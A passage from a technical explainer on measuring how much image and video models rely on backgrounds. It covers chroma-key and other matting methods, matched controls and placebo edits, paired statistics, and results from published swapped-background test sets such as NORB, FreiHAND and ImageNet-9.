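The jacket and hair pixels look identical against a green screen, but only the hair pixel changes against a blue one. Subtracting the screen's contribution then gives the correct colours, (0.2, 0.7, 0.2) for the jacket and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) for the hair's half of the pixel.

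The subject has to stay still between the two shots. Suppose the wearer moves an arm, so that one pixel contains the jacket in the first shot and bare blue screen in the second. The green channel then gives an alpha of 0.3 and the blue channel 0.2, and averaging them produces a faint ghost of the sleeve. The disagreement between the channels is at least a sign that something moved. Spill can also cause errors, since one screen tints the subject green and the other blue. If each screen adds 0.05 to its own colour on the jacket, alpha falls to 0.95.

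Using two screens therefore works better for mugs, fruit and museum specimens than for living frogs. According to Smirnov and colleagues, researchers used this method to create a public matting benchmark of about thirty small, motionless objects.

Smirnov and colleagues also tried the method with moving actors, in a studio whose LED walls switched between green and blue while the camera recorded 48 frames a second. The light on the actors stayed white, so the red channel looked much the same against both colours. Software used that channel to estimate how the actors had moved between frames and to line up the images, but some misalignment remained.

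### Lighting the subject in magenta

The main method in *Magenta Green Screen* lights the actors with only red and blue light in front of a glowing green background, so nothing they wear can reflect green. This makes the simplest keying formula, α = 1 − *G*/*G*ₖ, correct, because it assumes the foreground contains no green. Under magenta light, the jacket appears as (0.2, 0, 0.2) and gets an alpha of 1. The hair pixel appears as (0.2, 0.5, 0.2) and gets 0.5.

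Images from real cameras need some correction first. A camera's green sensor also responds slightly to red and blue light, so Smirnov and colleagues photographed a colour chart under each light and used the measurements to separate the channels. They also subtracted the light that bounced off the background panels. Their first experiments used inexpensive light wands and a white background, so an LED studio is not essential.

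The method gives a good matte but loses the subject's green channel. Under magenta light, a dark grey jacket of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and a green jacket with the same red and blue values would both appear as (0.2, 0, 0.2), so the image doesn't show which one was green. Averaging red and blue to fill in the missing channel would make both jackets grey. Smirnov and colleagues instead filmed each scene a second time under white light and trained a network on that footage to predict green from red and blue.

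In a visual comparison of one shot of a performer in a green dress, magenta lighting avoided the transparency that the automatic keyer had produced and preserved somewhat more of the performer's hair. The comparison did not include error measurements.

Small errors in the predicted colour matter less in background tests because the tester can reuse one cut-out on every background. The jacket stays the same across the images, even if its shade of green is slightly wrong. A large error could still make the subject harder to recognise on every background.

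### Keying by brightness on black cloth

Pöllabauer and colleagues separated objects from the background by brightness instead of colour. They placed the objects on black cloth that absorbs 99.99% of visible light and applied a brightness threshold. A green jacket is much brighter than this cloth, so its colour causes no problem. In principle, even a black shoe that reflects 2% of the light is 200 times as bright as the cloth, but a phone camera may still record both as nearly black. Clear glass would also look black except for its highlights.

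The researchers compared black cloth with a green screen by filming 21 household objects, including food packages, tools and a mug. They cut the objects out and pasted them at random sizes and angles onto random photographs. For each backdrop, they trained a detector (a model that finds objects and draws boxes around them) on the resulting images. The detector started from a network trained on other photographs, and they kept its early layers fixed because this worked best with pasted objects.

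They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises with correct detections and falls with false alarms, and average recall, which rises as the detector finds more of the objects. The scores below come from real photographs of the objects.

| Training images | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Green-screen cut-outs | 21.73 | 42.05 |
| Black-screen cut-outs | 24.27 | 46.56 |
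| Real photographs with original backgrounds | 50.88 | 62.28 |

Black cloth improved average precision by 2.5 points, or nearly 12% of the green-screen score. It raised the score for 13 of the 21 objects, but the results varied widely. For a can of potted meat, precision rose from 0.27 to 26.22, which accounts for about half of the average gain. For a large marker pen, it fell from 31.87 to 5.42, and for the mug it fell from 31.17 to 14.37. The main results do not include repeated training runs that would show how much of this variation was chance.

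The paper also swaps two labels in its discussion of mask quality. It defines "RBG" as real photographs with replaced backgrounds and "PBG" as computer renderings with replaced backgrounds. By these definitions, the real photographs scored 5.72 and the renderings 22.49. The researchers blame the low score on inaccurate masks around the real objects, which makes sense once the labels are corrected.

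However, an appendix gives RBG a score of about 25 to 26 on the same kind of test. RBG's average recall in the main results was 40.58, almost equal to the renderings' 40.74, so the precision of 5.72 looks suspicious. If the appendix is right, pasted real photographs did slightly better than either screen, and the results no longer support the argument about poor masks.

This study shows that black cloth can produce more useful training images than a green screen. It did not test whether the detectors relied on backgrounds, and it did not measure holes in the cut-outs directly. Its clearest practical lesson for testers may be to keep camera settings consistent, because a slight change between two clips made the same green screen look so different that the operator could not simply reuse the old threshold.

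### Masks from learned segmenters

Learned segmenters, like learned matting, do not depend on colour alone, so they can outline a green jacket on a city street, where a colour key would be useless. Segment Anything (SAM), a widely used family of these models, was trained on more than 11 million images and a billion masks. A user points to an object or draws a box around it, and the model produces a mask.

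This solves the problem of matching the screen, but the subject can still match its original surroundings. *Boosting Segment Anything Model to Generalize Visually Non-Salient Scenarios* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAM has difficulty separating subject from background when the contrast between them is low, as with camouflaged animals or objects in poor light. Its masks then leave out parts of the subject or include pieces of the background.

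*HFP-SAM* (2026) reports that SAM, without special training for the task, scored 0.765 on a set of camouflaged objects and 0.831 on a set of conspicuous ones, where 1 means a mask has exactly the right structure. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different images, so camouflage may not explain the whole gap.

An animal's resemblance to its background can affect detection and segmentation more than how much of the animal is visible. In examples from *SeamCam* (2026), a detector paired with a newer version of SAM found partly hidden animals that stood out from their surroundings, but it detected fully visible, well-camouflaged animals with low confidence and produced poor masks for them.

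Specialised models still make these mistakes. *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026) presents a method designed for camouflaged objects and shows some of its failures. The method merged a ghost pipefish with a rock of similar texture, and in another image it selected a striped object and missed the target. A pipefish cut-out made from the first result would carry part of the rock into every new scene.

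Models trained on camouflage also tend to mark an object when there is none. *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on 1,000 scenes with no object. Two marked an object in about 95% of the scenes, and the third did so in 20%. Even though a tester usually knows that the photograph contains a subject, a confident-looking mask is weak evidence that the model has found the right thing.

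A colour key damages green frogs on a green screen, and a segmenter is likely to segment green frogs on leaves poorly. Discarding these failures brings back the earlier bias, because it removes animals that resemble their usual habitat from the test set.

A tester who can film new images can combine segmentation with colour keying. The segmenter's mask identifies the solid interior of a green jacket, where alpha should be 1, and the colour key estimates alpha for the hair and other fine edges. The jacket's edge remains ambiguous on a green screen, so the tester would do better to film it against blue.

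## Which comparison isolates the background

Once a tester has a sound cut-out, the result depends on which images they compare.

### The effect of a swap

Let *C*(*s*, *b*) be the composite of subject *s* on background *b*, and let *f* be the model's score on an image. The score may be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or it may be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The effect of replacing background *b* with background *b*′ is

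effect = *f*(*C*(*s*, *b*′)) − *f*(*C*(*s*, *b*))

If a model gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 on a pasture and 0.4 when the same cow is placed on a beach, the effect of the background swap is −0.5. One pair is weak evidence, since a boat on that beach may have lowered the probability, so testers average over many subjects and backgrounds.

This number measures the effect of the background only if both images have the same subject and the same correct label, and the editing affects both equally.

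The half-transparent green jacket violates the premise that the subject stays the same, and so does software that relights a person to suit each scene. Resizing can violate it too, because a cow shrunk to fit a distant meadow loses detail that the model might have used.

The correct label can change if the new background contains another object the model could name. If you paste a cow onto a beach where a dog is playing, "dog" is a reasonable answer. In *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, Liao and Chen avoided this problem by taking backgrounds from a collection of 20,000 scenes that contained none of the classes under test.

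Other testers make backgrounds by removing the subject from a second photograph, and whatever remains of that subject can cause the same problem. A realistic result does not show that the subject is gone. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) used software to erase lesions from medical images and showed the results to two trainee physicians. They could barely tell edited images from unedited ones, yet they reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of the erased images. It is therefore worth asking people who don't know the intended label to name the subject in a sample of finished composites.

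The premise that the images are edited equally is the hardest to satisfy, because the same procedure can leave more visible flaws on one background than on another. *Deep Image Compositing* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes two common flaws: halos around the subject's outline and colour from the old background left in its edge. A dark halo around a white dog, for example, is hard to see against a forest at night but obvious against snow.

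### Why the original photograph is the wrong baseline

The simplest test compares accuracy on the original photographs with accuracy on the swapped composites. The drop in accuracy then reflects the composites' cut edges, missing shadows and mismatched light as well as the change of background. It can also reflect a change of scale, since a pasted cow may end up as tall as a beach hut.

A subject's size can help a model classify it. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on subjects against black, then tested it on photographs from which they had removed the subject's whole bounding box. The model still classified about 23% correctly, against 11% for random guessing, apparently because the size of the removed box was a clue to the class. A swap that changes the subject's size can therefore remove a useful clue that is unrelated to the scenery.

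These faults usually make the background look more important than it is. For one of the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, accuracy was 20 points lower on random backgrounds than on the original images, but 14 of those points were already lost on same-class backgrounds. The faults can also make the background look less important. A bicycle cut out of a crowded street and placed on an empty lawn becomes easier to see, which could hide some of the accuracy lost to the unfamiliar scene.

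### The matched control

A matched control is an image edited in the same way as the test image but with a background that does not mislead. For a cow pasted onto a beach, the control would be the same cut-out pasted onto a pasture from another photograph. Both images have a cut edge and imperfect lighting, so subtracting one score from the other removes any effect of these faults that the two images share. The background gap applies this subtraction to a whole test set. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) also uses it to measure a model's reliance on other cues, such as misleading text.

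Xiao and colleagues define the background gap using random backgrounds that can come from any class, including the subject's own. With nine equally common classes, about one in nine random backgrounds comes from the subject's class. If the true difference between same-class and other-class backgrounds were 10 points, the background gap would be about 8.9.

The control image should go through the same editing steps as the test image. If the beach backgrounds have a filled hole where a person used to stand, the pasture backgrounds should have one too. Both images should also have the same subject size and position, the same matte, the same compression and the same edge blending, if any.

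In Gurram's medical test, software erased a lesion from an image, then made a matched control by using the same tool to erase a patch of healthy tissue of the same shape, leaving the lesion intact. A further control edited only a ring around the lesion, starting two pixels outside it, in case a model was reacting to the location of the edit. Control edits reduced the rate at which a model denied an intact lesion after an unfamiliar kind of edit from 43% to between 16% and 23%.

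Gurram also criticises tests that replace the whole image, because the model's answer may then change in response to the image's general appearance. Background swaps have a milder form of this problem. Beaches are often brighter and emptier than pastures, so a difference in results between the two may partly reflect brightness or clutter.

Subtraction also assumes that editing reduces performance by the same amount on every background. If a ragged outline makes the cow harder to recognise, the model may rely on the background more than it would with a clean photograph. The background gap would then be larger on composites than in ordinary use. A tester can check for this by repeating part of the test with better mattes. If the gap shrinks as the outlines improve, the editing was probably inflating it.

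### Placebo edits

A placebo edit puts an image through the editing process without making the change under test. It shows how much the process alone affects the model's answers.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a placebo test of an image generator used to remove objects. The researchers gave the generator 500 photographs and told it to preserve their content. One vision-language model changed its top answer in 3.6% of cases after this placebo edit, compared with 9.4% when the generator removed an object from the same photographs. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the rates rose to 8.0% for the placebo and 13.8% for object removal. The difference was 5.8 points both times, but in the second experiment the placebo produced more than half as many changes as the real edit. Other editing tools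 affect the answers less. In Mohammad and Younis's tests on two models, placebo edits moved the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing an object did.

The natural placebo for a background swap is to paste the cut-out back onto its own cleaned background. For example, the tester cuts out a cow, fills the hole with plausible grass and puts the cow back where it stood. *DeePaste* (2021) notes that returning an object to its original location in a fixed camera's view keeps its size, colour and lighting right.

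The hole has to be slightly larger than the cut-out. If a hard-edged cut-out fits the hole exactly, it covers all the new grass, and the composite is the original photograph. With a larger hole, a thin band of new grass surrounds the cow and replaces its fringe and nearby shadow, much as a new background would.

The placebo and the matched control can be combined to show where accuracy is lost:

| Image | What changes from the row above |
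|---|---|
| Original photograph | – |
| Cut-out on its own cleaned background | Cut edges and missing contact shadow |
| Cut-out on another same-class background | Mismatched light and scale, and a different scene of the usual kind |
| Cut-out on an other-class background | The kind of scene |

Only the last step estimates the effect of a misleading background. Comparing the beach composite directly with the placebo would be a mistake, because in the placebo the cow's light and perspective still match its own field and any green fringe is less visible.

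### An invented example with 200 subjects

In a made-up example, a tester places each of 200 cut-outs on one same-class background and one other-class background. The model correctly labels 186 of the original photographs (93%), 170 of the same-class composites (85%) and 150 of the other-class composites (75%).

The raw drop from the originals to the other-class composites is 18 points. Compositing accounts for 8 of these, since the model loses them even when the kind of scene stays the same. The remaining 10 come from the background.

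To judge whether chance could explain the 10 points, the tester looks at the two answers for each subject together:

| | Right on other-class | Wrong on other-class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on same-class | 144 | 26 | 170 |
| Wrong on same-class | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The 144 subjects that the model got right on both backgrounds and the 24 that it got wrong on both do not favour either background. The evidence comes entirely from the other 32, which the model got right on only one background. If the background made no difference, these should split about evenly between the two, but they split 26 to 6.

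McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is. *FormInv* (2026) uses it to check whether rewording a mathematics problem changes a language model's answers. If the model classifies *b* subjects correctly only on same-class backgrounds and *c* correctly only on other-class ones, the statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*). Here the statistic is 20²/32 = 12.5, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. If the background had no effect, a value this large would occur about four times in 10,000 tests.

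The same counts give the standard error of the gap. For *n* subjects, it is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, which here is √30/200, or 2.7 points. The 95% interval is about 10 ± 5.4 points. If the tester had used different subjects for each kind of background, the interval would have been about ± 7.8 points, because differences between the subjects would have added noise.

The calculation treats the 200 pairs as independent. If the tester used only five beaches and one was very dark, the errors on that beach would tend to occur together, and the true uncertainty would be larger than calculated. Computing the interval with a bootstrap that resamples both backgrounds and subjects accounts for this.

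### Crossing every subject with every background

Using one background of each kind per subject leaves some of the result to luck, because one cow may get an easy beach and another a difficult one. A crossed design puts every subject on every background. This small grid, also invented, shows a model's answers for two cows and two camels:

| Subject | Pasture 1 | Pasture 2 | Desert 1 | Desert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
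| Cow A | right | right | right | right |
| Cow B | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Camel A | wrong | right | right | right |
| Camel B | wrong | wrong | right | right |

Every background counts as same-class for one animal and other-class for the other. If Pasture 1 is so dark that any animal is hard to see there, it lowers both the same-class and other-class averages, so the effect of the darkness tends to cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The same goes for differences in brightness or clutter between pastures and deserts. The cancellation works best when each class has the same number of subjects and backgrounds.

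The grid also shows whether errors are tied to particular subjects or particular backgrounds. The model misclassifies both camels on Pasture 1 but makes no errors on Desert 2. It misclassifies Camel B on both pastures, which suggests that it can recognise that camel only against a desert background.

Pairing each of 200 subjects with each of 200 backgrounds makes 40,000 composites, and the larger collections allow millions, so testers often use a sample of the pairings. More composites do not make up for having few subjects, because the 40,000 answers would still concern only 200 cut-outs, and a flaw in one cut-out could affect 200 answers.

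### Averages, flips and worst cases

Several measures can summarise the same grid, with quite different results. The model is right in 7 of the 8 same-class cells and 4 of the 8 other-class cells, an average gap of 37.5 percentage points. If each same-class answer is paired with each other-class answer for the same animal, the model gets one answer right and the other wrong in half of the pairs. It classifies only one animal in four correctly on every background. The worst-group accuracy is also 25%, for camels on pastures.

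The average gap is the easiest to interpret, but it can hide both large differences between groups and changes that cancel out. In the grid, the gap is 75 points for camels and zero for cows. In the example with 200 subjects, a second model might classify 46 subjects correctly only on same-class backgrounds and 26 only on other-class ones. Its gap would still be 10 points, but its answers would flip between right and wrong for 36% of subjects instead of 16%.

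The share of flips shows this instability, but some flips happen with any change of background, so the tester should also count flips between two same-class backgrounds. If those occur for 12% of subjects, a rate of 16% with other-class backgrounds is much less striking. Models that choose their words partly at random can even change their answer when given the same image twice.

Counting flips also ignores changes too small to alter the top answer. The total variation distance captures these changes by taking half the sum of the absolute changes in every answer's probability. If "cow" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and "horse" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the distance is 0.3. Random variation always raises the distance because it can't be negative, so this measure also needs a placebo for comparison.

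Looking for each subject's worst background reveals failures that an average would dilute. Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of subjects, at least one background made the model name the background's class instead of the subject's. But the more backgrounds a tester tries, the more likely the model is to fail on one by chance. If every background caused an error 2% of the time by chance, trying 100 would make the model fail at least once on about 87% of subjects. Counting only errors that match the background's class, as Xiao and colleagues did, makes accidental failures less likely. A tester can also try the same number of same-class backgrounds and compare the two error rates.

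Worst-group accuracy is useful when a model must work for every combination of subject and scene, but on its own it doesn't show that the background causes the errors. If a model labels 70% of waterbirds correctly on land and 72% on water, its worst-group accuracy is 70%, but the backgrounds differ by only 2 points and the model mainly has trouble recognizing waterbirds. Small groups also make the measure unreliable, because the lowest of several noisy scores is likely to be too low.

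For most purposes, the average gap with its interval and the accuracy of every group give a fair picture. Flips and worst backgrounds are better for finding specific failures to investigate.

### Choosing the backgrounds

A background gap applies only to the kinds of background tested. The gap may differ between cows on beaches and cows in kitchens, and it may differ again if most of the test backgrounds are meadows.

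Selecting backgrounds at random from a stated collection is a sensible way to estimate an average for that collection, but it is less suitable for seeing how a model's behaviour changes as scenes become stranger. In an early version of the Oxford work on background invariance testing, Liao, Zhang and Chen (2022) proposed ordering backgrounds by how closely their content relates to the original photograph.

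A program first lists what is in the photograph, such as sky and trees. The method then looks up related things in a network built from a large set of images. The strength of the link from one thing to another is the share of images containing the first that also contain the second. If 50 images show sky and 30 of those also show trees, the link from sky to trees has a strength of 0.6. Following the links leads first to closely related things, such as a botanic garden, and then to more distant ones. The tester picks backgrounds that contain these things.

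Liao and Chen compared this approach with four others on 250 models, using 32 backgrounds per subject. For each model, they plotted how its responses varied as the backgrounds became less similar to the original. Three machine-learning practitioners then judged from the plots whether each model was affected by backgrounds, unaffected or borderline.

The table gives two measures and a score that combines them. One measure is the share of a model's neurons that the backgrounds activated, which Liao and Chen used as a sign of variety. The other is the agreement among the three judges, where 1 is perfect. The combined score, F1, is in the last column and is high only when both measures are high.

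| How the backgrounds were chosen | Neurons activated | Agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.681 | 0.384 | 0.491 |
| Nearest to the original | 0.133 | 0.906 | 0.232 |
| Spread evenly by distance | 0.667 | 0.531 | 0.591 |
| By keywords from CLIP | 0.591 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| By linked keywords | 0.652 | 0.649 | 0.650 |

The nearest backgrounds were so alike that they produced consistent judgements but tested very little. Random backgrounds were varied, but the judges saw different patterns from one run to the next. Linked keywords had the best combined score, though only slightly better than CLIP's, and the score's equal weighting of variety and agreement is a matter of choice. A varied set of backgrounds could also activate many neurons without including the scene that misleads the model.

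The plots revealed differences that the accuracy figures did not. Four models matched in both average and worst-case accuracy, but the judges failed two, passed one and called the other borderline. One of the failed models gave high confidence to its wrong answers.

Liao and Chen also skipped any background whose composite scored below a threshold on an automatic realism measure. This removes badly matched images, but it may also remove some of the unusual scenes that would mislead a model most.

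A tester can use the ordering without the plots by dividing backgrounds into same-class, related and distant groups and drawing at random from each. The tester should do this before running the model, as with repairs to cut-outs.

### When a generator makes the background

The comparison assumes that the subject stays the same, but an image generator can alter it. *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024) describes one such fault, called object expansion, in which the generator extends the subject past its original outline while filling in the background. A handbag might gain a second strap, for example. The paper's method reduced the expansion by a factor of 3.6 on average but did not eliminate it. Comparing only the pixels inside the original mask would miss the new strap, so the tester should outline the subject again in the finished image and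 compare the two shapes.

Generators that insert an existing object into a scene have similar problems. In a comparison in *PICS* (2026), the tool ObjectStitch did not reliably preserve the object's identity. Both ObjectStitch and another tool, AnyDoor, left faults along the boundary where one inserted object partly covered another.

Malik and colleagues found a simple way to detect damage to the subject while examining LANCE, a method that edits photographs by changing their captions. LANCE's edits had lowered the average accuracy of seven classifiers by 12 points. The researchers masked the background in both the original and the edited images and ran the classifiers again. Accuracy was still much lower on the edited images, even with the new backgrounds hidden, so at least part of the drop came from distorted subjects.

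Generators also reproduce associations from their own training data. When Liao and Chen tried a generator, it added fish to the sea and an insect to a flower. Fish and insects were two of the nine classes being tested, so these additions made the correct label ambiguous. Xiao and colleagues had avoided generators for this reason and filled holes with repeated strips of the existing background.

Some of these associations may be hard for a person to see. When Malik and colleagues generated backgrounds from a prompt that named the subject's class, the average accuracy of seven CLIP models rose from 77.4% to 81.6%, while the average for the seven ordinary classifiers fell from 97.7% to 94.7%. They suggest that CLIP may have benefited because the generator used CLIP's text component to interpret the prompt. If so, generated backgrounds can raise the accuracy of a model that shares a component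 with the generator.

Automatic checks can catch some bad edits. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check for single-object edits that requires enough change inside the object's mask and little outside it. For a background swap, the tester would reverse the rule and require little change inside the subject's mask.

Even good generators produce many edits that fail such checks. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, only 35.5% of candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from another passed the automatic filters. The researchers then checked 141 examples by hand and judged 87.9% of the edits and their descriptions correct.

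*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people checked every edited image without knowing the intended answer and accepted 510 of 936 (54.5%). They accepted 90.2% of edits that changed the shape of a traffic sign and 88.9% of those that changed an animal's colour, but only 36.4% of those that changed an animal's number of legs. These edits altered the subject or its position, so the rates for new backgrounds could differ.

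Rejecting edits can bias a test, just as discarding cut-outs can. If a generator fails most often on unusual scenes, the measured background gap may be too small. The tester should report the acceptance rate for each kind of background and, where possible, use the same subjects in every group.

Accepted images still carry marks of the generator, so the control images need them too. Wang and colleagues ran their unaltered scenes through the same generator or created them with it, instead of comparing its edits with raw photographs. For text, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) has a language model rewrite a passage and then rewrite it back, and compares the two rewrites. This removes the bias if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effects on the score are additive. The equivalent for a photo of a cow would be to generate a beach behind it, generate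 a pasture from that result, and compare the two generated images. However, the cow in the pasture image would have gone through one more edit, and damage to the subject tends to grow with each edit.

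## What swapped-background test sets have found

Published tests that place subjects on new backgrounds date back to at least 2004. Many of the early ones, including most that used chroma keying, were designed to make recognition harder or to produce better training images. Their scores are therefore weaker evidence about background shortcuts than scores from later tests with a matched control.

### Green toys on cluttered backgrounds

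LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) introduced NORB, a set of photographs of 50 toys, in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*. The toys were ten each of four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. They painted every toy the same bright green, which removed colour and texture as clues and left mainly shape. Each toy stood on a grey, computer-controlled turntable. Two cameras photographed it from 36 directions and 9 heights under 6 lighting arrangements, which gave 3,888 images per toy and 194,400 in total.

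NORB's toys were painted in the key colour, the reverse of film-studio practice, so the software kept the green and discarded the grey. No part of a toy could be removed by mistake for matching the key colour. NYU's *NORB* project page shows the steps: a chroma-keyed mask of the toy, a map of how much its shadow darkened the turntable, and a composite that uses both. The toys therefore cast shadows on their new backgrounds.

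The researchers also scaled each toy so that its longest side, across all its pictures, was 80 pixels. Otherwise size would have helped to identify the class, as most of the aeroplanes were larger than the human figures. The final images were greyscale. Half the toys served for training and the other half for testing, with these error rates for convolutional networks:

| Background | Error rate |
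|---|---|
| Plain, toy centred | 6.6–6.8% |
| Plain, toy slightly moved, turned or resized | 7.1% |
| Natural textures | 10.6% |
| Clutter, with a second toy near the edge | 16.7% |
| The same clutter, seen by one camera | 39.9% |

Clutter more than doubled the error rate, but the test sets differed in more than their backgrounds. The textured and cluttered sets included pictures with no toy in the centre, so the network had a sixth possible answer. In the cluttered set, a second toy sometimes covered part of the first. Many of the network's errors on that set came from labelling toys as empty background, and it mistook 20% of the cars for trucks.

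NORB also can't reveal a background shortcut. LeCun and colleagues chose the backgrounds at random, so no background predicted a class, and each of these networks was trained and tested on the same kind of background. The results show how hard it is to find a shape in clutter. A second camera made this much easier, probably because the toy and its background were at different depths. The network and its training also affected the results. For a network of almost the same size, NYU lists errors of only 7.8% with two cameras and 20.8% with one.

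### Hands, bodies and robots filmed against a screen

Later researchers filmed people and robots against green screens to train models for use in other settings. They compared training on the raw footage with training on composites to see whether new backgrounds helped.

In *FreiHAND*, Zimmermann, Ceylan and colleagues (2019) trained a network to locate the joints of a hand in three dimensions. They trained it on images of hands in front of a green screen and tested it on images of hands in two indoor locations and one outdoors. They scored the network from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the estimated joints were closer to the true ones.

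| Training images | Score on real backgrounds |
|---|---|
| Raw green-screen images | 0.440 |
| Hands pasted onto random backgrounds | 0.508 |
| Pasted, then adjusted by a network that matches subject and background | 0.628 |
| Pasted, then recoloured using samples of the true colours | 0.643 |
| Several processed versions together | 0.678 |

New backgrounds alone added 0.068 to the score, and matching the hand to its background added a further 0.120. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute the second gain to removing green that had bled into the edges of the hands. To support this, they applied the same processing to computer-generated hands, which had not been filmed against a green screen. The score for those hands was 0.508 before processing and between 0.472 and 0.517 afterwards. In this experiment, leftover screen colour seems to have lowered the score more than the lack of varied backgrounds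 did.

The gains were smaller for a different network pretrained on ImageNet, which scored 0.436 with raw images, 0.468 with pasted backgrounds and 0.523 with everything combined.

Mehta, Rhodin and colleagues (2016), in *Monocular 3D Human Pose Estimation In The Wild Using Improved CNN Supervision*, did something similar for whole bodies. They filmed eight actors with 14 cameras in a green-screen studio. Some of the clothes were a single plain colour, so software could replace their texture, as well as the background and the look of a chair. The table gives the percentage of joints the network placed within 150 mm of the right position.

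| Network's earlier training | New training images | Green-screen studio | Ordinary studio | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Unedited | 67.6 | 39.6 | 28.5 |
| ImageNet | New backgrounds and textures | 73.5 | 53.1 | 37.9 |
| Body poses in ordinary photographs | Unedited | 84.1 | 68.9 | 59.6 |
| Body poses in ordinary photographs | New backgrounds and textures | 82.6 | 66.7 | 62.0 |

The network in the first row scored 28 points lower without the green screen, and editing the training images reduced this drop to about 20 points. This is consistent with the network relying on a clean green background. However, the editing also changed the clothes, and the outdoor clips came from a separate recording project, so neither the original drop nor the improvement can be attributed to the background alone.

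In the lower half of the table, however, where the network had first learned about poses from ordinary photographs, the edited images brought no overall benefit (71.7% against 72.5% for the unedited ones), although they still helped a little outdoors. The network had apparently already learned from real scenes most of what it could learn from the composites.

In the robot study, Teoh and colleagues tested a robot on eight tasks, such as opening a drawer and stacking cups, in three rooms it had not seen in training. They kept the objects in the same positions relative to the robot. The robot succeeded in 55% of attempts when trained on unedited images, 70% when the images had standard edits such as colour changes and small shifts, and 91% when random textures replaced the green screen. When realistic rooms from an image generator replaced the green screen in the same footage, the robot succeeded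 in 77% of attempts.

Variety seems to have mattered more than realism. In a follow-up on two of the tasks, success was 48% without background replacement, 65% with plain colours and 87% with richly varied textures. These figures compare training methods. They don't measure how much a new background alone lowers a robot's success rate, because a new room also has different light. The number of attempts also suggests that the 55% figure combines results from robots trained in front of the screen and robots trained in an ordinary living room.

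In another experiment, Teoh and colleagues keyed the subject itself, as NORB had. They trained a robot to pick up a green cup, and software replaced the cup's green surface with other textures. Average success with other cups, cans, cubes and a soft toy rose from 45% to 61%, but success with cups fell from 95% to 83%.

### Actions on the wrong background

Tests of action recognition come closer to measuring a shortcut, because they use backgrounds that suggest a specific wrong answer. Several use the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT), which produced the mismatched clips mentioned earlier. According to *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025), the toolkit makes three versions of a video: one with the person removed and the gap filled in, one with a single colour behind the person, and one with the person placed on the filled-in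 background of a video from another class.

Researchers then count how often the model predicts the person's action and how often it predicts the action associated with the background. Papers define the background score differently. Zhou and colleagues divide by all clips, while *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* divides only by the clips the model got wrong. If a model predicts the person's action in 40 of 100 clips and the background's in 30, its background score is 30% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

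Zhou and colleagues tested Slow-Only, a video classifier; SigLIP2, which matches images with text as CLIP does; and two sizes of InternVL3, a vision-language model. Each clip had five possible answers: the person's action, the background's action and three others chosen at random.

| Model | Person's action | Background's action | Another action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 29% | 54% | 17% |
| SigLIP2 | 25% | 59% | 16% |
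| Slow-Only | 36% | 55% | 9% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 46% | 48% | 6% |

When the larger InternVL3 answered wrongly, it chose the background's action about 89% of the time. If the background had no influence, wrong answers would be spread roughly evenly over the four wrong options, with about 25% on each.

The larger InternVL3 was right more often than the smaller one, almost entirely because it chose fewer of the random actions. It gave background answers at nearly the same rate. Showing the model more frames raised the share of correct answers and lowered the share of background answers. CLIP and SigLIP2 were limited to one frame, so they could not use movement.

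The averages also combine very different results for different backgrounds. Choosing from 400 actions, CLIP labeled 89% of the clips with a weather-forecast background as "presenting weather forecast". For clips with backgrounds from ballet or clarinet videos, it never chose the background's action. This may be because weather studios look distinctive, while people play the clarinet in many kinds of places.

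A model can also rely on a person's appearance instead of their movement. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2022) uses two sets of videos. The first puts moving people on new background images. The second tests for reliance on appearance by keeping the same appearance but removing all motion. A model that depends on movement should do badly on these frozen clips. A high score would mean that the model was relying on clues such as clothing or a racket in someone's hand.

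Zhou and colleagues also varied the instructions they gave GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model OpenAI released in 2024. Telling the model to consider only the person lowered the rate of background answers by 4.75 percentage points compared with a neutral question, and telling it to consider only the background raised the rate. They then had a second model, GPT-4.1, revise the instructions over 20 rounds, using the scores from each round as feedback. The largest reduction was 9.85 points, which may slightly overstate the improvement because it is the best of 20 results.

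The wording of the question therefore accounts for part of the measured reliance on backgrounds. Testers comparing two models should give both the same instructions, preferably in more than one wording. GPT-4o mini's scores are a poor guide to the leading commercial models of 2026, because OpenAI has since released far stronger models.

### ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues defined the background gap for the test set ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

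The researchers cut out the subjects with GrabCut, an older algorithm that starts from a rectangle around the subject and separates the pixels inside it largely by colour. Like a colour key, it works poorly when the subject and its surroundings look alike. The researchers discarded images on which it failed and removed very poor cut-outs from the test set by hand. These exclusions probably left fewer well-camouflaged animals in the test.

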